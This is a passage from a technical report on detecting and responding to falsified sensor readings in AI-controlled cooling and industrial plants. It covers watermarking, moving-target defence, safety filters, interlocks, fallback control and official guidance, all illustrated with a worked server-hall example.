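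The limit depends on $\epsilon$, an upper bound on the error in the learned $\hat{Q}$. With true readings, every average eventually settles within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero, so the detector flags an attack if any average exceeds this limit.

How much an attack moves the averages depends on the quality of the imitation. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the next states after a given action and $\hat{p}$ the probabilities in the imitation. The shift is

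$$\left| \sum_{x'} \big(p(x') - \hat{p}(x')\big)\big(R(x') + \gamma V(x')\big) \right|$$

where $R(x')$ is the reward for reaching $x'$ and $V(x')$ is its true value. $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest such shift over all combinations of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the detector can guarantee both to find the attack and to avoid false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate, if

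$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 1.9. Suppose that after some action, the server hall either cools, worth 10 in reward and later value, or overheats, worth 0. If the hall cools 10% of the time in reality but 40% of the time in the imitation, the shift is $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, which exceeds 1.9, so the guarantee holds. If it cools only 25% of the time in the imitation, the shift is 1.5 and the guarantee no longer holds.

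The condition is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every combination of state and action. If the imitation is exactly right about even one combination, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero. The detector may still find the attack from its other averages, but the theorem no longer guarantees detection. Intermittent attacks weaken the evidence further. If the adversary attacks a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the condition becomes $\nu\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, so in the example, guaranteed detection of an attack that runs half the time would require a $\Phi_{\min}$ above 3.8.

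An adversary who watches for longer builds a better imitation, so the controller must also learn for longer. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the controller's learning time needs to grow only in proportion to the adversary's, and that no detector can improve on this except by a constant factor. That factor can be large, since the required time also scales with

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

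Their experiment used $\gamma = 0.4$, which makes this about 9. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 3,610, roughly 400 times as much. A cooling controller that plans hours ahead would need a high $\gamma$.

The experiment used a toy problem in which a program moves unsteadily along a line of 11 positions and earns the most reward in the middle. The controller detected the attack when it had five times as much training data as the adversary. In repeated trials, the training it needed grew in step with the adversary's, as the theory predicts.

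Plant controllers work with continuous readings and often with neural networks, and Rani and Franceschetti leave both to future work. They also leave open how to handle a plant that changes after training, so a clogged filter could also set off the alarm.

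## Can a controller test its sensors by changing its own commands?

A controller can also test its sensors actively, by making a small, unpredictable change to a command and checking that the readings respond as the physics requires. In the server hall, where $x = s + Q/G$, raising the supply-air setpoint by 0.5 K should eventually raise the hall temperature by 0.5 K. If someone is replaying last night's readings, the reported temperature won't show this rise, because the controller didn't make that change last night.

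An AI controller already changes its setpoints often, but those changes may not expose a replay of old sensor readings. Suppose last night's load was 60 kW, the controller chose 19 °C and the hall settled at 25 °C. If an attacker replays those readings tonight, the controller chooses 19 °C again, and the recorded 25 °C matches its model's prediction. The test change therefore has to depend on something other than the readings, such as a random number generator.

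A single change proves little, since the hall's temperature also varies for other reasons. Suppose the controller adds either +0.5 K or −0.5 K at random every two hours, which gives the hall time to settle. Write $\phi_k$ for the change in period $k$, $y_k$ for the hall reading at the end of the period and $\hat{y}_k$ for the reading the model predicts without the change. The measured response is

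$$h = \frac{\sum_k \phi_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)}{\sum_k \phi_k^2}$$

$h$ should be near 1 if the readings are true and near 0 if they are a replay. If other influences typically shift each reading by 0.5 K, independently of one another, the uncertainty in $h$ after $n$ periods is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Nine periods, or 18 hours, are enough to separate 1 from 0 by three standard errors. Changes half as large would need 36 periods, or three days. The hall can overheat in 21 minutes, so this version of the test is useful only against long-lasting falsification.

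### Physical watermarking

Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a secret random signal to a controller's commands in 2009, as a way to detect replay. Engineers call this physical watermarking. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues (2017), in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, set out the method for a linear plant with known equations. At each step, the controller sends

$$u_k = u_k^* + \Delta u_k$$

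where $u_k^*$ is the best command and $\Delta u_k$ is the watermark. A detector that knows the watermark predicts the readings and calculates the residuals $z_k$. It then adds up their squares over the last $N$ steps, scaled by their normal covariance $S$:

$$g_k = \sum_{t=k-N+1}^{k} z_t^{\top} S^{-1} z_t$$

This chi-square statistic averages $Nm$ in normal operation, where $m$ is the number of sensors. Without a watermark, many controllers' prediction software soon produces predictions that match a replayed recording, and the statistic looks normal again. If the controller adds a watermark, the recording contains the response to old random changes instead of the current ones, so the residuals and the statistic increase. A stronger watermark increases the statistic further.

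Every watermark moves the plant away from its best operation. Weerakkody and colleagues measure this loss with the controller's own cost function, a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort. In their simulation of four connected water tanks, they illustrated detection at a 5% false-alarm probability with a watermark that raised the function's value by 30%. This is a substantial loss of control quality, though it does not mean 30% more energy use. Designers can cap the increase and look for the watermark that raises the detection statistic most within that limit.

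The method depends on keeping the actual commands secret, because an adversary who can read them and knows the plant's equations can calculate the right response and put it into the false readings. Encrypting the commands helps, but the random numbers must also be hard to predict. Weerakkody and colleagues warn that if the generator is weak, an insider could work out its key from past data and predict every later watermark.

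Keeping the watermark secret is not always enough either. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme catches adversaries who only eavesdrop, but can miss those who also infer a model of the plant. An adversary can also add an error to the live readings instead of replacing them, which preserves the watermark's effect.

Suppose both thermometers in the server hall read 4 K low, as in the coordinated falsification described earlier. When the controller raises the setpoint by 0.5 K, both readings rise by 0.5 K, so the test passes and the hall stays too hot. The test cannot check the load meter, whose reading does not depend on the supply temperature.

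### A watermark on real water pipes

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested the method on WADI, the water-distribution testbed. They overrode the ordinary controllers on the inlet valves of six consumer tanks and moved the valves at random between 25% and 45% open, which still met demand on average. The detector compared the distribution of the residuals with the distribution the watermark should produce.

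Using 250 readings at a time, the detector caught every replay at five of the tanks but only 71% at the sixth. With 10 readings at a time, it caught between 53% and 88%, depending on the tank. Ahmed and colleagues replayed recordings made without a watermark, which are easier to detect than recordings that contain an old watermark.

Finding a usable signal took some experimenting. Small valve movements did not show up in the flow readings, and movements above 45% made little difference because the flow was already near its maximum. The valve also had to stay in each position long enough for the flow to settle.

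### Adding noise to setpoints

The watermark can also go on the setpoint, which suits a supervisory controller better. In *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, Dai, He and colleagues (2024) observe that most plants hold their setpoints constant. A detector trained on normal data from these plants therefore can't learn how a measurement responds when its setpoint changes. They add Gaussian noise to the setpoints so that the detector can learn this relationship and later detect when it no longer holds.

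They first analyse a linear plant with a conventional controller:

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + w_{k+1}$$

Here $w$ is random process noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. Adding noise $\Delta s_k$ to the setpoint changes the command by $\beta \Delta s_k$, where $\beta$ depends only on the controller's gains and time step. Setpoint noise therefore works as a watermark on the command. With $g_k$ for the command the controller would have sent without the latest noise, the detector calculates

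$$e_{k+1} = y_{k+1} - a y_k - b g_k$$

and applies two tests. With true readings, the long-run average of $e_{k+1}^2$ is $b^2\beta^2\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2$, where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the setpoint noise. The average of $(e_{k+1} - b\beta\Delta s_k)^2$ is $\sigma_w^2$. The second test subtracts the effect of the noise that the controller has just added, so a recording made under different noise fails it.

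Dai and colleagues adapt a proof from *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) to show that readings that pass both tests have zero average distortion. The proof assumes exact values of $a$ and $b$, uncompromised controllers and actuators, and an adversary who cannot see the setpoint changes. It also averages the distortion over unlimited time, so a brief falsification could cause harm and still leave the average at zero.

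For nonlinear plants, Dai and colleagues replace the equations with detectors that learn from data, and the proof no longer applies. They tested this version on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measured variables. Once an hour, they changed the reactor-level setpoint by a random amount about as large as the reading's normal variation. They then ran nine attacks on the level sensor, three of each type. The table shows the results for TranAD, one of five detectors they tried.

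| Attack | Score, constant setpoint | Score, varied setpoint | Mean detection time, constant | Mean detection time, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings blocked | 92.53% | 93.13% | 3.57 hours | 3.68 hours |
| Delayed replay | 87.06% | 98.46% | 5.71 hours | 1.42 hours |
| Injected values | 95.23% | 99.56% | 2.63 hours | 0.62 hours |

The score is the area under the curve of true alarms against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector rates a random moment under attack as more suspicious than a random normal moment, so guessing would score 50%. The score improves most for replay attacks, as the theory suggests.

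In a second test, the adversary could choose any sensor. Dai and colleagues varied all seven setpoints by smaller amounts and ran 15 attacks on different sensors. Scores were much lower than in the first test, but varying the setpoints helped about as much on average, raising the average score from 62.87% to 68.88%. The score rose for 11 attacks and fell for four, in one case from 57% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. Noise on one setpoint can disturb other parts of the plant, which may make some attacks harder to detect.

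Varying the reactor-level setpoint raised the plant's running cost only slightly, from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour. Dai and colleagues report this as a 2.42% increase, but the two figures differ by only about 0.02%. Average production stayed the same, though production varied slightly more. They measured these effects with noise on only one of the seven setpoints.

### Moving-target defence

A watermark changes only the commands, while moving-target defence changes the plant or its data system so that an adversary's knowledge of it becomes outdated.

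In the server hall, the controller could secretly vary the airflow. Suppose someone imitates a quiet evening by reporting a load of 60 kW on both meters and subtracting 4 K from the hall reading. The supply air is at 19 °C and the hall is at 29 °C, so the hall thermometer shows 25 °C, which is consistent with the false load. If the controller then increases the airflow by 25%, $G$ rises from 10 to 12.5 kW/K. A true load of 60 kW would now put the hall at 23.8 °C. The real load of 100 kW puts it at 27 °C, so the thermometer shows 23 °C, which is 0.8 K too low. A change of setpoint would have missed this falsification. Varying the airflow would still miss the version with two shifted thermometers, because the difference between them stays correct.

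Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching a small extra system to the plant, such as a circuit whose resistances change with a secret random sequence. Its sensors respond to the plant's true condition in a way only the defender can predict. They simulated this on the four water tanks with an adversary who pushed the water levels off target and subtracted the effect from the readings. An adversary who knew the secret sequence made large changes without being detected, but one who knew only its statistical pattern was detected even when the changes were small.

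They also describe plants that switch at random between several modes of operation. Switching can let a defender identify more corrupted sensors than the limit Fawzi and colleagues found for a fixed plant. However, the analysis assumes the adversary does not use past readings and commands to plan the attack.

In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) instead shuffle the identity labels on a power grid's sensor readings before sending them to the control centre, which restores the order. An attacker who alters what looks like sensor 7's reading may really be altering sensor 12's, so false readings designed to agree with each other no longer do.

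The control centre can restore the labels in under 2 milliseconds using a shared secret number, the seed. It can also restore them without a secret by using a learned model to predict each sensor's value and software to match the readings to the predictions, but this takes about 60 times as long. Every few seconds, a learned program decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how many to restore by each method.

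Without shuffling, 30.6% of false readings in a simulated 14-bus grid (a bus is a connection point) reached their intended sensor undetected. When the learned program controlled the shuffling, the figure fell to 2.2%, and it stayed below 3% on grids of 57 and 118 buses. Haider and colleagues then trained an adversary that could see how much the system was shuffling. Undetected attacks on the 14-bus grid rose only to 2.6%, but the average error in the grid's estimated readings at the targeted sensors rose from about 15% to 38%.

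They also tested the defence against an adversary who had stolen the seed. When the system shuffled 20% of the sensors and relied on the seed alone, 46% of false readings reached their targets undetected, more than with no defence. Restoring the labels with the stolen seed put many false values back where the adversary wanted them.

On a real-time test rig with one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones, the defence neutralised 290 of 342 attacked sets of readings, about 85%. After each reshuffle, the new labels took an average of 78 milliseconds to come into use (2.6% of the three-second cycle) and at most 383 milliseconds. Shuffling labels does not protect against a false value that arises in the sensor itself.

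### What active tests cost

Frequent changes wear out equipment and use energy. Ahmed and colleagues note that changing a valve's position less often reduces both effects, but gives an adversary more time to learn each watermark value. They expect both effects to be small for modern valves, some of which last for more than 200 million cycles. A valve that moved every five minutes would take about 1,900 years to reach that number. The effects can be larger for other machines. The power a fan uses rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so moving 25% more air through the server hall takes nearly twice the fan power. Equipment that can only switch on or off may not suit a watermark.

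A test can also disturb the product or reduce a safety margin. Dai and colleagues would leave some setpoints unchanged because safety or quality depends on them. In the server hall, a 0.5 K rise uses a quarter of the 2 K margin. Testing only with cooler air would avoid this but use more energy.

Slow processes take longer to respond to a changed command, which delays detection. TranAD's fastest average detection time in the simulated chemical plant, 0.62 hours, is longer than the server hall takes to overheat. In a nonlinear plant, it is also harder to predict how much a given disturbance will improve detection. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that engineers can calculate both the disturbance and the resulting improvement exactly for linear systems, but that extending the methods to nonlinear systems is not straightforward.

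Varying the strength of the test can save money. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a program to keep the watermark weak in normal operation and strengthen it when a detector's output suggests falsified data. They tested it on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a physical stepper motor, and report faster detection and less disturbance than with fixed watermarks. The program needs a simulator built from the machine's normal data, separate tuning for each process and a safe upper limit on the watermark.

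### When the controller is learned

An AI controller may treat the test's effect as a real disturbance and correct for it. Suppose the controller sets 19 °C, the test adds 0.5 K and the hall warms to 25.5 °C. The controller may then lower its next setpoint by 0.5 K, which cancels the test. A detector that accounts only for the added 0.5 K will predict a warmer hall and may raise a false alarm. Using the total setpoint corrects the prediction, but the temperature barely changes, so the readings give little evidence of whether the sensor data is genuine.

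Retraining raises a similar problem. If the log shows the controller's choice of 19 °C instead of the 19.5 °C that the equipment received, the controller learns from slightly wrong data. Logging the true setpoint solves this, and the random changes may also help the controller learn, as the experimental actions in the Trane trials were meant to do. But the log then contains the secret test value, and anyone who can read it in time can add the expected response to the false readings. Engineers could keep each test value out of the shared database until that test is over.

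None of these studies tests an active check on an AI controller that chooses setpoints. Dai and colleagues simulated a plant with conventional control loops, and the learned program in *DynaMark* chooses the watermark rather than the plant's ordinary commands.

The closest experiment is in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. A neural network chooses the robot's movements from camera images, and an adversary may replace those images with a recording. The defence adds a watermark to the movements and uses a second network to predict how a compressed version of the images should change. A third learned component sets the watermark's strength and is penalised in training for letting the robot come too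 close to the person.

If the evidence of replay persists, the system ignores the camera and stops the arm using measurements of the arm's position and speed, which the design assumes are trustworthy. The robot responds to a test within moments and can stop if the test fails, whereas a cooling plant may take hours to respond while the servers keep producing heat.

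## What should the system do when it cannot trust a reading?

Unlike the simulated robot arm, a server hall has no safe resting state, so the system has to send a setpoint even when it cannot trust the load meter. The right setpoint depends on which evidence is still reliable.

### Choosing a setpoint without the suspect reading

Suppose the reported load drops from 100 to 60 kW, the AI controller raises the setpoint from 15 to 19 °C, and a check then marks the load reading as suspect. The drop may be real or false, so a good response keeps the hall below 27 °C either way. The table shows the temperature at which the hall would settle.

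| Response | Setpoint | Hall if the load is 100 kW | Hall if the load is 60 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the latest command | 19 °C | 29 °C | 25 °C |
| Return to the command from before the drop | 15 °C | 25 °C | 21 °C |
| Estimate the load from a usual evening | 19 °C | 29 °C | 25 °C |
| Estimate the load from an accurate electricity meter | 15 or 19 °C | 25 °C | 25 °C |
| Cap the setpoint at 16 °C | 16 °C | 26 °C | 22 °C |
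| Fallback controller that uses the same load reading | 19 °C | 29 °C | 25 °C |
| Fallback controller with a constant setpoint | 15 °C | 25 °C | 21 °C |

An estimate preserves the energy savings if it draws on data that the falsification did not affect. Estimates from past data are riskier. Luo and colleagues describe how the software in the Trane trials filled a small gap in a sensor's readings with an earlier value from a set look-back period. This works for a dropped message but not for a load that has just jumped. An adversary could exploit the substitution by making the load meter fail in an obvious way on an unusually busy evening. Software that fell back on the usual 60 kW would then let the hall overheat without having received a plausible false reading.

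Engineers can allow for error in the estimate by using the top of its range. If the estimate is 60 kW but could be 20 kW too low, the controller should plan for 80 kW and send a setpoint of 17 °C. The range should widen with time since the last trusted reading.

Holding a command suits short interruptions and steady loads. It is dangerous when the load is rising. If the system holds the evening setpoint of 19 °C while the load climbs from 60 to 100 kW, the hall heads for 29 °C. A held setpoint $s$ is safe only if

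$$s + \frac{Q_{\max}}{G} < 27$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the highest load that could occur during the hold. The held command may also be harmful already, because the false reading shaped it before the alarm. With a slow falsification, going back an hour hardly helps, since the command was almost as wrong then.

When updates stop, many industrial controllers hold the last reading. In a loop with integral action, the command can then keep changing, because a held error $e$ moves it by $nK_ie$ after $n$ samples. If $K_i$ is 2 percentage points of valve opening per kelvin and the held error is 0.5 K, the valve moves one point per sample and crosses half its range in 50 samples. Holding the command instead of the reading prevents this movement.

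A temporary cap on the setpoint requires no estimate and uses extra energy only while the reading is in doubt. It works only if one direction is clearly safer. In the server hall, colder air is safer, but in the incubator that Tu and colleagues tested, both heat and cold could hurt the infant. A cap of 16 °C also fails if the load can exceed 110 kW or if the chiller cannot make air that cold.

Even a simple, well-tested fallback controller inherits the error if it reads the same false sensor. Holding the setpoint constant does not help either if someone has shifted the readings of the supply thermometer that the local controller follows. Engineers therefore have to trace every input to the fallback, including the inputs to the local loops beneath it.

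The handover itself can jolt equipment. When a proportional-integral loop takes over a valve, engineers can start it from the present opening $u$ by setting its integral sum to

$$\Sigma = \frac{u - K_p e}{K_i}$$

A smooth start also begins from whatever command the false reading produced, so the fallback should be able to move away from it quickly.

### Asking an operator

An operator can bring in evidence that the software lacks, but often sees the same false readings. In the server hall, the energy-balance check raised its alarm at minute 10, and the hall passed 27 °C at minute 21. That left the operator 11 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act. The screen showed a load of 60 kW, a predicted temperature of 25 °C and a thermometer reading of 26.1 °C, so a reasonable operator might have blamed the thermometer.

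CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators know about them. It also warns that people who rely on automation may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The system can ease the time pressure by sending the safe setpoint first and asking the operator afterwards. The hall then stays cool if nobody answers, and an operator who confirms that the load really is 60 kW can restore 19 °C. The operator needs to check the load using a source other than the screen, such as the meter's own display.

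*The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes that buyers test new systems by showing inconsistent data on the operator display and measuring how quickly operators recognise it.

### Shutting down

A shutdown is safe if the process stays safe once it stops, and if its parts stop in the right order. In the server hall, switching off the cooling before the servers could make them overheat. In the simulated chemical reactor of Cárdenas and colleagues, a closed purge valve let the pressure rise, so closing the valves in an arbitrary order could also be dangerous while feedstock was still entering.

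Eurasia Review argues that engineers cannot apply "fail closed" as a universal rule. A pump, furnace or railway may need carefully defined local behaviour when outside services fail. An owner can withdraw remote permission to edit a controller while the local loop and the independent safety functions keep running. The plant's hazard analysis should determine which equipment to stop.

### Limits on the command

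Designers can also limit the harm before anyone suspects the reading. The fixed range of 14 to 22 °C does not block a command of 19 °C. A rate limit delays the harm but does not prevent it. If the setpoint can rise by only 1 K every five minutes, starting at once, it reaches 19 °C after 15 minutes instead of immediately, and the hall passes 27 °C after about 29 minutes instead of 21. The extra eight minutes help only if a detector or a person acts during that time.

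A rate limit can also delay recovery. If it applies in both directions, the setpoint returns from 19 to 15 °C as slowly as it rose, so in this hall the limit should let the setpoint fall faster than it rises.

A limit computed from independent evidence works better. Write $Q_E$ for the load on the electricity meter, and let the local controller refuse any setpoint above

$$s_{\max} = 26 - \frac{Q_E}{G}$$

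When the true load is 100 kW, the highest permitted setpoint is 16 °C. The AI controller requests 19 °C, the local controller applies 16 °C, and the hall settles at 26 °C. When the load really is 60 kW, the limit rises to 20 °C, so the local controller applies the efficient setpoint of 19 °C. The limit leads to the different setpoints without any detector or alarm, even though the AI controller received identical data on both evenings.

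If the electricity meter reads too low by $\epsilon$, the hall can reach $26 + \epsilon/G$ °C, so it stays below 27 °C as long as the error is less than 10 kW. An adversary who falsifies both load readings by 40 kW defeats the limit. The meter should therefore connect directly to the device that enforces the limit, so that an intruder in the shared database cannot change both readings.

### Why a safety filter offers no guarantee here

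A safety filter is software that checks each command from a learned controller against a model of the plant and blocks those that the model predicts would be unsafe. With $f(Q, s)$ for the hall temperature that follows from load $Q$ and setpoint $s$, the filter permits

$$U(\hat{Q}) = \{\, s : f(\hat{Q}, s) < 27 \,\}$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the reported load. If $\hat{Q}$ is the true load and the model is right, every permitted setpoint keeps the hall within its limit. With the false report, the filter calculates $f(60, 19) = 25$ °C and lets the command through, while the hall goes to $f(100, 19) = 29$ °C. The mathematics of the filter is correct, but its guarantee concerns a hall with a load of 60 kW.

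Luo and colleagues state a similar condition for the Trane trials, where the controller's filter ensures compliance only if its prediction model is correct. The inputs must also be accurate, because even a perfect model predicts the wrong temperature if it is given the wrong load.

A filter can allow for errors by accepting only setpoints that are safe for every load consistent with the report. If the true load could exceed the report by up to $\epsilon$, the rule becomes

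$$s < 27 - \frac{\hat{Q} + \epsilon}{G}$$

When the reported load is 60 kW and $\epsilon$ is 5 kW, the filter allows any setpoint below 20.5 °C. If $\epsilon$ is 40 kW, the limit falls to 17 °C, as it did for a policy trained to tolerate errors of that size. Independent measurements make the filter less restrictive because they rule out some of the possible loads.

### Why an interlock needs its own sensor

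A safety interlock that uses the same sensor as the controller is exposed to the same errors. Suppose an interlock switches off the servers when the hall thermometer reads 30 °C. If someone falsifies the reading to be 4 K too low, the interlock trips only when the true temperature reaches 34 °C. With a load of 100 kW and the warmest permitted supply air, the hall settles at 32 °C, so the interlock never trips.

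With its own accurate thermometer, the interlock would trip at 30 °C as intended. However, the false load reading leaves the hall at 29 °C, so the interlock still would not respond. Engineers could use the same independent thermometer for an earlier override that forces the setpoint to 14 °C once the hall reaches 26.5 °C. After the false load report, the override would act at about minute 14 and bring the hall back towards 24 °C without a shutdown.

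The interlock also has to be separate from the control program. The attackers described in the 2026 FBI advisory disabled shutdown logic by altering the controllers' programs. A thermostat wired directly to a power relay has no program to alter, though someone could still interfere with it by heating it. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments.

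### Safeguards in the documented AI controllers

Google's data-centre system has eight safety mechanisms, according to Gamble and Gao. The AI controller estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those in which it has low confidence. The chosen action must then pass two checks, one against limits the operators defined and one by the local control system. If the AI controller violates a limit, the plant switches automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can take over at any time and return to the site's conventional rules.

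A plausible false reading could pass the confidence test. Networks trained on many quiet evenings should be confident about a load of 60 kW. They might be less confident about an unfamiliar combination, such as 60 kW with supply air at 19 °C and a hall at 29 °C, but their training doesn't guarantee this.

The value of the second check depends on its inputs. A local system that compares the command only with fixed limits would accept 19 °C. One that calculated the limit from its own wired sensors could catch a reading that someone had altered on its way to the cloud. Gamble and Gao do not specify separate sensors for this check. They do say that Google deliberately kept the AI controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings. This restriction limits the harm from any bad command, whatever caused it.

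In the Trane trials, the building's rule-based program ran the building by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the building accepted the AI controller's setpoints. Control returned to the program automatically if the AI controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Trane or the AI team could also end AI control manually. The building's own system ran safety checks and could modify a command before passing it on.

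These triggers respond to bad data that causes visible trouble. Luo and colleagues found some data problems only through close monitoring, or after noticing that the building had switched away from the AI controller. But a false reading that makes the supply water appear to be within its limit would not trigger a return to the rule-based program. Returning to that program did not guarantee safe operation either, since it broke the defined limits about as often as the AI controller did.

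The hotel system, which has so far run only in shadow, has a limit on how fast a valve can move. With $a_t$ for the opening that the policy requests and $\bar{a}_t$ for the opening after the limit, both in percent, Ali and colleagues calculate

$$\bar{a}_t = \text{clip}\big(\bar{a}_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - \bar{a}_{t-1},\, -10,\, 10),\; 0,\; 100\big)$$

where clip confines a value to the stated range. The valve can move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, counted from the last command that the equipment carried out, whoever sent it. If a room at 25 °C appears to be at 22 °C and the policy asks for the valve to close from 60%, closing takes at least six cycles, or half an hour. This protects well against a single wild reading, but a steady false one still closes the valve.

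A unit also loses AI control automatically when its measured violation rate reaches 0.60. In the room with the false 22 °C reading, the software measures no violation, so this safeguard would not act. The threshold is lenient even with accurate readings, since a unit could be in violation more than half the time and keep AI control. However, both safeguards have an advantage over a learned defence, because they have no trainable settings that false training data could weaken.

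None of the documented safeguards would reliably stop a steady, plausible false reading. They were built mainly to handle bad decisions, lost connections and violations that the sensors report accurately. Google's local check could stop some false readings if it uses sensors that the adversary has not compromised.

### False alarms and forced shutdowns

Every response has a cost, and an adversary may want to impose it. Suppose a response costs $C$ and prevents a harm $H$, and the chance that the danger is real is $p$. The response is worthwhile on average if

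$$C < pH$$

Suppose, for illustration, that overheating would do 100 units of harm, a night of colder air 1 unit and a server shutdown 50. Colder air is then justified once the chance of real danger passes 1%, and a shutdown only once it passes 50%. A plant should therefore respond to weak evidence with reversible steps that do little harm, and shut down servers only on strong evidence. CISA asks owners to learn the ratio of a system's false alarms to its true ones, which they need to estimate $p$, the chance that the danger is real.

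If an alarm stops the plant, an adversary who wants an outage can cause one by sending an absurd reading that trips the alarm, which is much easier than producing a plausible false one. A stricter detector makes this worse because more readings can trip it. Requiring two of three independent sensors to agree before a shutdown prevents one false sensor from causing or blocking it.

The system also needs a rule for leaving fallback control. In the Trane trials, Trane had to switch AI control back on manually, so one bad reading could suspend the energy savings until someone did. If AI control resumed automatically, an adversary could switch the plant back and forth between controllers, and frequent switching wears machinery. Luo and colleagues had to prevent chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours. A minimum time in fallback control would limit the switching and still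 allow an automatic return.

### Returning to normal control

The plant needs a trusted reading before the AI controller takes over again, and the controller itself may need repair. If the controller trained on false readings, owners can restore a version from before the falsification began. In principle this is easy in the hotel system, where a technician can restore an earlier policy by copying a file, but it is hard to know which version is old enough.

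The hotel system trains its policy every night, with a penalty for departing from the advice of an existing version, the reference. In the live setup that Ali and colleagues describe, the reference is the original policy, which limits how far false data could shift later versions. If the reference were instead replaced at every update, small nightly changes could add up, as they did when the server hall's detector retrained on false residuals.

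A restored controller can first run in shadow mode, where staff compare its advice with the fallback's actions. The hotel design requires at least five hours in shadow mode and a predicted violation rate below 0.40, unless an operator approves the change. Those predictions also depend on sensor readings, so the trial is weak evidence until someone has verified the sensors.

Staff also have to know which controller is in charge. During development of the hotel system, tests showed that 78 of 104 units reported an active status while the software was withholding their commands. An operator who believed that status might wait for a controller that was doing nothing.

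Machine learning might also speed up recovery. *Recovery of cyber manufacturing systems from false data injection attacks on sensors* (2025) compares a reinforcement-learning recovery program with a conventional controller in two sensor-attack scenarios, and reports that the former significantly improved downtime, throughput and efficiency. Two scenarios are a narrow basis for choosing a recovery method. A recovery program that reads the falsified sensor would also be acting on false data, like any other fallback that relies on it.

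### What official guidance asks for

CISA and its eight partner agencies cover most of these responses in their guidance of December 2025:

- **Alternative sensors.** Where AI actively changes control logic, owners should use safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person can intervene.
- **Known safe bounds.** Owners should record a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore a system from backup.
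- **Logs.** They should log inputs, outputs and times, and give the AI system an identity in the logs that differs from those of people and other machines.
- **Return to non-AI control.** They should set thresholds for this return and have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

The alternative sensors address falsified readings most directly. How well the other measures work depends on how owners apply them. Fixed bounds would still allow 19 °C, and a threshold on measured performance does not help while the measurements are false. A log that contains only the 60 kW the controller received does not show the true load, so owners should also log the value at the meter.

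The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system standing access to the plant's network. This suits a system that only gives advice, but an AI controller needs a connection back into the plant to send setpoints. Owners can restrict that connection to setpoints within limits that the local controller enforces.

The guidance is voluntary. It recommends limiting AI control that runs without a human in the loop, but Google's and Trane's systems acted every five minutes without approval for each command. An operator who had to approve 288 commands a day could give each one little thought, so it is probably better for people to focus on the exceptions.

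Newer US guidance focuses on access. NIST is revising its *Guide to Operational Technology Security*. In January, its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) said the revision aimed to align the guide with other security standards and respond to changing threats. NIST released a new draft on 21 September, with comments due by 30 November. According to Eurasia Review, the draft covers connectivity, system management and zero trust, alongside operational safety, reliability and performance. Its account mentions no specific requirement to verify that a sensor reading is true.

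Zero trust is an approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on 8 October on applying it to industrial systems, mainly for defence and national security systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the approach continuously verifies users, devices, workflows and communications, a list that does not include sensor readings. Such checks could stop an intruder from writing a false load to the database, but they could not stop someone from heating a temperature sensor with a hairdryer.

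Many plants do not protect readings even in transit, because they still run old versions of common industrial protocols, although secure versions have existed since the early 2000s. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) describes interviews in which operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did. Many also assumed that they would have to encrypt all traffic, which would make faults harder to trace, but traffic that is only signed remains readable.

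A joint US guide to zero trust from April 2026 advises owners to align their response to cyber incidents with existing safety procedures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*. In the server hall, a security team would confirm with the plant's engineers that the setpoint was back at 15 °C before disconnecting a suspect load meter.
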